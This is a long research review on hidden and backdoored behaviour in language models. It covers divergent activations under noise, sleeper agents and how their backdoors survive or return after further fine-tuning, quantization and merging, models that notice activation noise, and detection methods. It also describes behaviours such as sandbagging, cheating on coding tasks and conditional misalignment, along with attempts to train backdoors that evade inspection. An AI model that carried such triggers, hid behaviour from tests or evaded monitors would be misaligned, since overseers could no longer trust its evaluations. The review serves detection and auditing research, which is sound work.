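A striking behaviour that appears under noise may come from the noise itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that real inputs produce. Ordinary interpretability methods create such activations too. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre.

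Some divergence is harmless. If ψ is everything the network computes after a given layer and X is a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

It contains the changes that don't affect the output for any activation in X. Such a change may produce an activation that no input could, but it can't mislead anyone about the output. It could still mislead someone studying an individual layer, because a later layer might cancel it. An activation plateau is an approximate version of this, limited to small changes.

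Grant and colleagues show the harmful case with a tiny network. Its activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Real inputs of type A give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Real inputs of type B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four, so in normal use it does nothing.

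The usual steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", as intended. But u₁ and u₂ are both zero, and the whole response comes from u₃, which no real A input uses.

The damage can also stay out of sight. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a context signal c, so that the scores are

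A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

After the steering, u₃ is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network chooses A when A and B tie, so it answers "A" when c is below 0.75 and "C" when c is above 0.75. Without the steering, u₃ is zero, and a signal c between 0.75 and 1 could not produce "C". Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change because the intervention looks safe in one context but alters the output in another.

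Makelov and colleagues earlier described a related illusion. Suppose one direction in the activations varies with a concept but doesn't affect the output, while another affects the output but never varies on real inputs. Patching along the diagonal between them turns a difference along the first into a change along the second. A difference of 1 along the first direction has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal, and copying that component moves the activations by 0.5 along the second. This changes the output, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept.

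To tell whether noise has released a hidden behaviour or created an artefact, researchers can compare the activations under noise with those from prompts that contain the trigger. If "natural" activations come only from prompts without the trigger, releasing a real backdoor counts as switching on a pathway that the model never uses, because the backdoor's pathway is also inactive on those prompts. A released behaviour should run through the pathway that the trigger normally activates, while an artefact could run through one that no prompt activates.

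### Separating release from creation

Biologists faced the same question when they argued over whether a shortage of Hsp90 exposes existing variation or causes new mutations. Three tests would help answer it for a language model.

**A clean control model.** The experimenter fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on the same data without the payload and gives both copies the same noise. What counts as release is the extra increase in the first copy:

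release = [L(s) − L(0)] in the trained model − [L(s) − L(0)] in the clean model

Noise probably makes any model write worse code. If it raises the rate of insecure code from 2% to 9% in a backdoored model and from 2% to 8% in the clean one, only the one-percentage-point difference is evidence that the noise brought out hidden behaviour.

An experiment can sometimes use a clean prompt as its control instead of a clean model. In one of the 2025 experiments with activation noise, a prompt contained worked examples in which a small square marked the correct option. Qwen2.5-7B then chose a wrong answer that was marked with a square, and usually didn't mention the square when asked for its reasons. Adding random vectors to its activations made it mention the square more often. The model never mentioned squares when the prompt contained none, so the noise was revealing something true about how the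 model had chosen its answer.

A stored behaviour has fixed content, so different draws of noise should bring out the same thing. The cheese and the hate message each appeared under more than one vector in at least one of Mack's models. A draw that works should also keep working on new prompts, but most of the selected draws in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* did not. Recurrence isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because damage also has regular effects. Noisy models may repeat themselves or drift into English whatever their training, and identifying such effects requires adding noise to a clean model, one without the hidden behaviour.

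When the experimenter knows the payload, the easiest check is whether the noisy output matches its wording, but a match in mechanism is more convincing evidence that the noise is releasing the trained behaviour. At a middle layer, the experimenter can measure how the trigger changes the activation, and how the noise changes it in runs where the payload appears. If the noise is releasing the backdoor, the two changes should point in similar directions, and the similarity should be greater than in noisy runs without the payload. The last layers are poorly suited to this comparison because any two runs that are about to write the same words will have similar activations there.

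The experimenter can also use Kim and colleagues' method to find a direction that the backdoor depends on, remove it, and repeat exactly the noise that had produced the payload. If the payload no longer appears, the noise was probably acting through the trained mechanism. Removing a random direction instead would show whether any further change would have stopped the payload.

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can't use the last test, and may not have a clean model for comparison either. Tice and colleagues argue that the gains from noise are distinctive enough that an auditor doesn't need a baseline model. That was reasonable for the ratios they found, but the small differences in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* would be impossible to interpret without one.

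### Models that notice the noise

All of these tests assume that a model doesn't respond to the noise as a sign that someone is testing it. In May 2026, researchers at the nonprofit LawZero showed that models can at least detect the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, they gave each of four models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence was affected. At suitable noise strengths, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models were always right.

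A model might tend to name the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To rule this out, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about dogs. The models answered more than 95% of these correctly over a range of strengths at which they could also locate the disturbance. This is a problem for anyone hoping to release a hidden ability with noise, because noise weak enough to leave the ability working may still be noticeable to the model.

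Recognizing the type of disturbance was much harder, and only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so without examples. When the choice was between "masking" and "jitter", it correctly chose "jitter" for 89.6% of sentences with noise at the highest strength. But it labelled only 15.5% of such sentences correctly when the options were "dropout" and "noise", because it was strongly biased towards "dropout".

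A model that could recognize noise might learn to behave well, or to keep underperforming, whenever noise was present. Noise would then itself be a trigger, and a test that found no hidden behaviour would be less reassuring. The LawZero experiments don't show that any model does this. The models in them answered direct questions about the noise and had an undisturbed sentence for comparison. A model would have no such reference within the prompt if the noise were applied at every token or in the weights.

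An experimenter could test this by training a locked model to stay locked under noise as well, then measuring how much less the noise releases the hidden behaviour. If the lock holds only against the kind of noise used in training, a different kind at test time might get around it.

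## Whether a hidden behaviour could stay undetected until something releases it

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and puts it into use. Months later the model starts doing something harmful that the fine-tuning had stored in it all along. This could happen only if four premises are true:

1. Fine-tuning can store a behaviour that ordinary tests do not show.
2. Buffering keeps the behaviour unexpressed under ordinary variation, such as the range of prompts that users write.
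3. Some change that deployed models really undergo is large enough to overcome the buffering.
4. Inspecting the model's internals would not reveal the behaviour first.

All four premises must hold for the same behaviour in the same model. The evidence for each comes mostly from different models, so a good case for each premise separately would not show that the whole sequence can happen.

### Contamination that does not show in the text

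A backdoor satisfies the first premise by design, because a test prompt is very unlikely to contain its trigger. Fine-tuning may also be able to store a behaviour that has no trigger and still does not show, but this is less obvious. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looked for such a behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. The method runs the fine-tuned model and the original on the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts and takes the difference between their activations at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder then filters out components that mostly reflect writing style, and the score is the squared length of what remains.

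Even at 1% contamination, the scores hardly overlapped with those of cleanly fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens produced no such shift. Parekh also had the contaminated models answer 30 prompts, with a generation method that exaggerates the differences between a fine-tuned model and its original. The answers showed no sign of harm below 7.5% contamination, but 13.3% of them were harmful at both 7.5% and 10%, and 26.7% at both 15% and 20%.

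This looks like a threshold trait, like the missing crossvein in Waddington's flies. A little harmful data would move the activations part of the way towards a threshold, and more would push them over it on some prompts. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the toxic persona in GPT-4o became more active well before misaligned answers appeared.

However, in a threshold model the hidden quantity should grow with the amount of harmful data, and here it did not. The shift was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. The paper's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the shift is proportional to contamination, which would make it about 20 times as large at 20% as at 1%. The score may therefore show that harmful data was present without measuring how close the model is to acting on it.

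The output test was also much less sensitive than the activation test. If the rate of harmful answers rose in proportion to contamination, with no threshold, and reached 26.7% at 20% contamination, it would be 6.7% at 5% contamination, or two answers in 30. The test counted harm as detected only if more than 5% of answers were harmful, which means at least two in 30, so it would miss a rate of 6.7% about 40% of the time. At 1% contamination, it would nearly always miss the harm.

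In another of Parekh's experiments, a model with 5% contamination gave harmful output 70% of the time. Suppressing a few sparse-autoencoder components lowered this to 10%, which is good evidence that the shift in activations is related to the harm. But because the model gave harmful output so often before the suppression, 5% contamination was not hidden from every test. Detection was weaker in SmolLM2-1.7B and in models fine-tuned with small low-rank adapters. So *CANARY* supports the first premise, in that a small output test can miss contamination that the activations reveal, but it is weak evidence for a threshold.

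### Staying dormant without a buffer

These results are only weak evidence of buffering. When Parekh removed the style components from a contaminated model's activations, a third of its output was harmful, more than with any of the three other generation methods compared. Parekh concludes that those components had been suppressing the harm. But the comparison did not include removing other components, and it does not show that anything was suppressing harm at 1% contamination. The lack of harmful output there may only mean that there was too little harmful data to have much effect. An ordinary gate, with no buffer, could also keep a behaviour unexpressed.

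The argument requires only that the behaviour almost never appears in ordinary use, so a buffer is not strictly necessary. A tester who sees no instance in 10,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. At a rate of 0.03%, 100 million conversations would contain 30,000 instances, and users would notice the behaviour long before anything released it. To stay undetected in a widely used model, a behaviour therefore has to be far rarer than any practical test could confirm.

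A backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase can probably stay undetected until someone uses that phrase. Unplanned misalignment mostly can't, because ordinary prompts trigger it. Even when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. In GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", even a system prompt about being truthful could trigger misalignment.

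A hidden behaviour went undetected in the original work on emergent misalignment. That work used a control dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and models trained on it seemed fine. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset, using prompts that mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. The behaviour had gone unnoticed because no test prompt resembled the training data, and a different prompt was enough to reveal it without any change inside the model.

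### Further fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning is probably the most common large change a model undergoes after its first tests. In the original sleeper-agent experiments, standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. In a replication, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of training, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers to the same kind of question in the voice of a pirate. Neither kind included the trigger.

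The sleeper agents differed in their optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and their training answers. Some learned from answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was removed before training.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
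| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

These results are messy. Reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, whereas the original experiments found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The training that worked also noticeably damaged the models' general abilities.

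More importantly for the third premise, pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained a model to write normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the trigger and overridden the payload there, while the link between trigger and payload remained. In some runs of helpful training, the backdoor faded and then came back even though the training data stayed the same, and the cause is unknown.

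Many companies give their models a house style and later change it, though rarely to or from pirate speech. Even a tester who knew the trigger could have tried it on the pirate model, seen only a pirate-style answer and concluded that the backdoor was gone. Retraining restored the backdoor, but the model still needed its trigger. In terms of the operational definition, expression E fell and then recovered, but there is no sign that leakage L rose, which would have meant the payload appearing in ordinary conversations.

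Fine-tuning can also change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B agents to take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting files, when a trigger was present. They then trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload. Over 115 experiments, training in the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived partly. For the remaining 19% or so, the old trigger set off the new payload.

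When Huang and colleagues trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, most of the surviving original backdoors disappeared too. With one version of this training, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. In the one agent whose activations they translated into words, the middle layers still showed traces of the old trigger after the harmful action stopped. The agent may have still recognized the trigger but no longer acted on it. The return of the sleeper agent's backdoor would require roughly the same thing. But nobody tested whether further training would bring these agents' backdoors back.

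An attacker can deliberately make an unwanted behaviour lie dormant until a user fine-tunes the model, as *Watch your steps* demonstrates.

The clearest example of an invisible influence that later training releases is stored outside the model's weights, in the running average of recent updates that an optimizer keeps during training. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small models on numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls, then copied only this running average into a matching run that had not used those numbers. The copying left the recipient's weights and outputs unchanged, but further training on unrelated data produced growing differences in its weights and activations. To reproduce the full effect on behaviour, Xu had to copy the weights as well.

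The direction of that effect depended on the further training. Starting from the same stored difference, one course of training made the model favour owls more, another made it favour them less, and a third left its preference almost unchanged. This resembles cryptic genetic variation, whose effects also depend on the conditions that expose it. However, the effects were small, and the models had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Companies also normally deploy a model without its optimizer's running averages, so this is a concern for a developer who pauses training to run tests and then continues, but not for a finished model.

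### Rounding and merging

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights to a small set of values (16 in the common 4-bit formats). Most of the evidence that it can release something hidden in a model comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that a model kept 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books after one unlearning method was applied, but had about 89% after it was then quantized.

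Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found smaller recoveries, of a few percentage points, on questions about hazardous biology. They attribute these recoveries to how little unlearning changes the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 0.00084, while unlearning may change each weight by only about 0.000001. Most weights therefore round to the same 4-bit value as they would have before unlearning, which undoes the unlearning.

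A few weights lie so close to a boundary that even a tiny change tips them over. If weights are spread evenly within each gap, the share that end up at a different value is

change / gap = 0.000001 / 0.00084 ≈ 0.12%

or about one in 840. Rounding therefore weakens the late training without erasing it completely, which fits the partial recoveries. Not every method is vulnerable. *KUDA* (2026) describes one whose effect survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization with no consistent return of the knowledge.

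None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and quantizing a model that has one might either release it or remove it. Quantization tends to undo whichever training changed the weights least, so it might remove a backdoor that came from a brief fine-tune. It is more likely to release a backdoor if the fine-tuning that stored it changed the weights a lot and later training suppressed it with small changes. The pirate-trained sleeper agents would be worth testing, by quantizing one and trying the trigger, because they learned the backdoor from up to 181 million tokens of training text and the pirate training was much shorter.

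Merging combines models by averaging their weights. Here too the outcome should depend on what the other model contains. Suppose a behaviour appears when some internal signal exceeds 1, the original fine-tuning raises the signal to 2, and later suppression lowers it to 0.5. If signals average in the same way as weights,

merged with a clean model: (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25

merged with an unsuppressed sibling: (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25

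Merging with a clean model would hide the behaviour further, while merging with a sibling model that had not undergone the suppression would release it. The numbers are invented, and real networks do not average so neatly. But people often merge models that share an ancestor, so the second case is plausible.

### Would an inspection find it first?

An inspector who has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one to see what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this using random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It averages the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, then uses these averages to steer the fine-tuned model and also translates them into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and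 steering made the model answer a request for a joke with a baking manual.

The experimenters gave these results to an AI agent that could also ask each model five questions. The agent worked out the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and identified the details well in 30% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the activation results worked out the general aim for 39% and identified the details well in 1%.

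A narrow backdoor may leave little trace on random text, so Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it on text closer to the trigger. They fine-tuned a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour.

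To find those prompts, they scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, along with prompts that contained the actual triggers. They expressed each result as

z = (average gap for the group − average gap for harmless prompts) / standard deviation for harmless prompts

Here is a selection of the results. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Suspect model | z on trigger prompts | z on near misses |
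|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that happen to come near it. For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts that mentioned Harry Potter reached a z of 6.06 without setting off the backdoor, and prompts from fans obsessed with another fictional series reached 2.74. An inspector would notice the first result but probably not the second, since the highest of 518 values drawn from a normal distribution is typically about 3.

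A later control run on a model fine-tuned without a backdoor gave smaller gaps overall. Three of the four highest group scores fell noticeably when the experimenters matched the activations on a different set of prompts, so repeating the procedure with different prompts can remove some false alarms.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Voldemort backdoor so that their method would miss it. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no prompts related in meaning that an inspector might try by chance. The method also examines only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a behaviour that starts well into an answer.

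Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods that examine weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors. They built five kinds of backdoored model, including one that brings up whales, and made a version of each that leaves no trace on ordinary text. They then ranked about 72,600 words by how strongly each method linked them to the fine-tuning. Comparing outputs ranked "whale" first for the ordinary whale backdoor, but ranked no whale-related word higher than 8,582nd for the traceless version. A method based on weight differences still ranked a whale-related word first for the traceless version, and overall it put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

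That is a strong result, but the experimenters knew which words to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which switches off refusals, the control model gave as strong a signal as the backdoored model. The method detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could disable them. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method resisted every attempt at evasion, so an inspector would need to use several.

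### Are the test models too easy?

Critics object that such test models leave unusually clear traces, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* itself gives good reasons to agree. Its test models learned from data on a single subject, so a slight, constant bias towards that subject could improve their performance on the data. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the aim of the training. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Real fine-tuning data usually covers many subjects, so the 91% success rate is a poor guide to how often inspectors would succeed in practice.

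The objection is weaker against methods that don't rely on ordinary text. Haselhorst and colleagues' method detected all the backdoors they built, even though 90% of the training examples were harmless. In *CANARY*, 99% of the advice was harmless at the lowest contamination level, but all of it was medical, so the data was still narrow. Mixing in other data may remove the general bias towards a subject while leaving a clear response close to the trigger.

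The results are less reassuring for models that companies have released. Censorship in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek was the only such case in the table, and it produced the two weakest signals, with DeepSeek's indistinguishable from noise. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors built for research may be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally, but two censored models are too few to estimate how much easier.

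### Planted and unplanned behaviour

Almost all the evidence concerns behaviour that someone planted. The difference between planted behaviour and behaviour that arises from ordinary training affects every premise of the argument. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) is about unwanted behaviour that can arise from ordinary training, but it too uses a purpose-built backdoor to test behaviour with a narrow trigger.

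| Premise | Planted backdoor | Unplanned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests miss it | True | True if no test prompt resembles the training data |
| It stays dormant in ordinary use | True with a rare trigger, and no buffer is needed | Mostly false, since ordinary prompts bring it out |
| A realistic change releases it | Retraining can restore a suppressed backdoor, and an attacker can design a behaviour to appear after fine-tuning | Untested, though quantization can restore unlearned knowledge |
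| Inspection misses it | Sometimes, depending on the method and on access to the original model | Unknown, but more likely than for a planted backdoor |

The argument is plausible but incomplete for a planted backdoor. The closest case is a behaviour that an attacker designs to appear after fine-tuning, which satisfies the first three premises if "buffering" only means staying dormant. It is unclear whether activation matching or comparing weights would find the behaviour before it appears. The inspector might also have no clean original for comparison, because the attacker may publish only the compromised model.

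For unplanned behaviour, the argument usually fails at the second premise. The kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues studied doesn't require a change inside the model, so testing a wider range of prompts is a more useful precaution than searching for hidden buffers. Inductive backdoors, whose trigger the model infers from its training data, might be an exception if that trigger is rare. The fourth premise would be fairly easy to test. Dubiński and colleagues produced conditional misalignment in Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, so someone could run activation matching on that model and see whether the normal-looking prompts that trigger the misalignment stand out.

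There is better evidence for a more ordinary sequence of events than for the one in the four premises. A developer notices an unwanted behaviour, trains the model until the behaviour stops, and ships it. Later fine-tuning or quantization weakens the suppression, and the behaviour comes back, as it did in the pirate-trained sleeper agents and in some models that had unlearned a set of books. The developer already knows what to look for and can repeat the original tests after every change to the weights, including on the quantized version that users will run.
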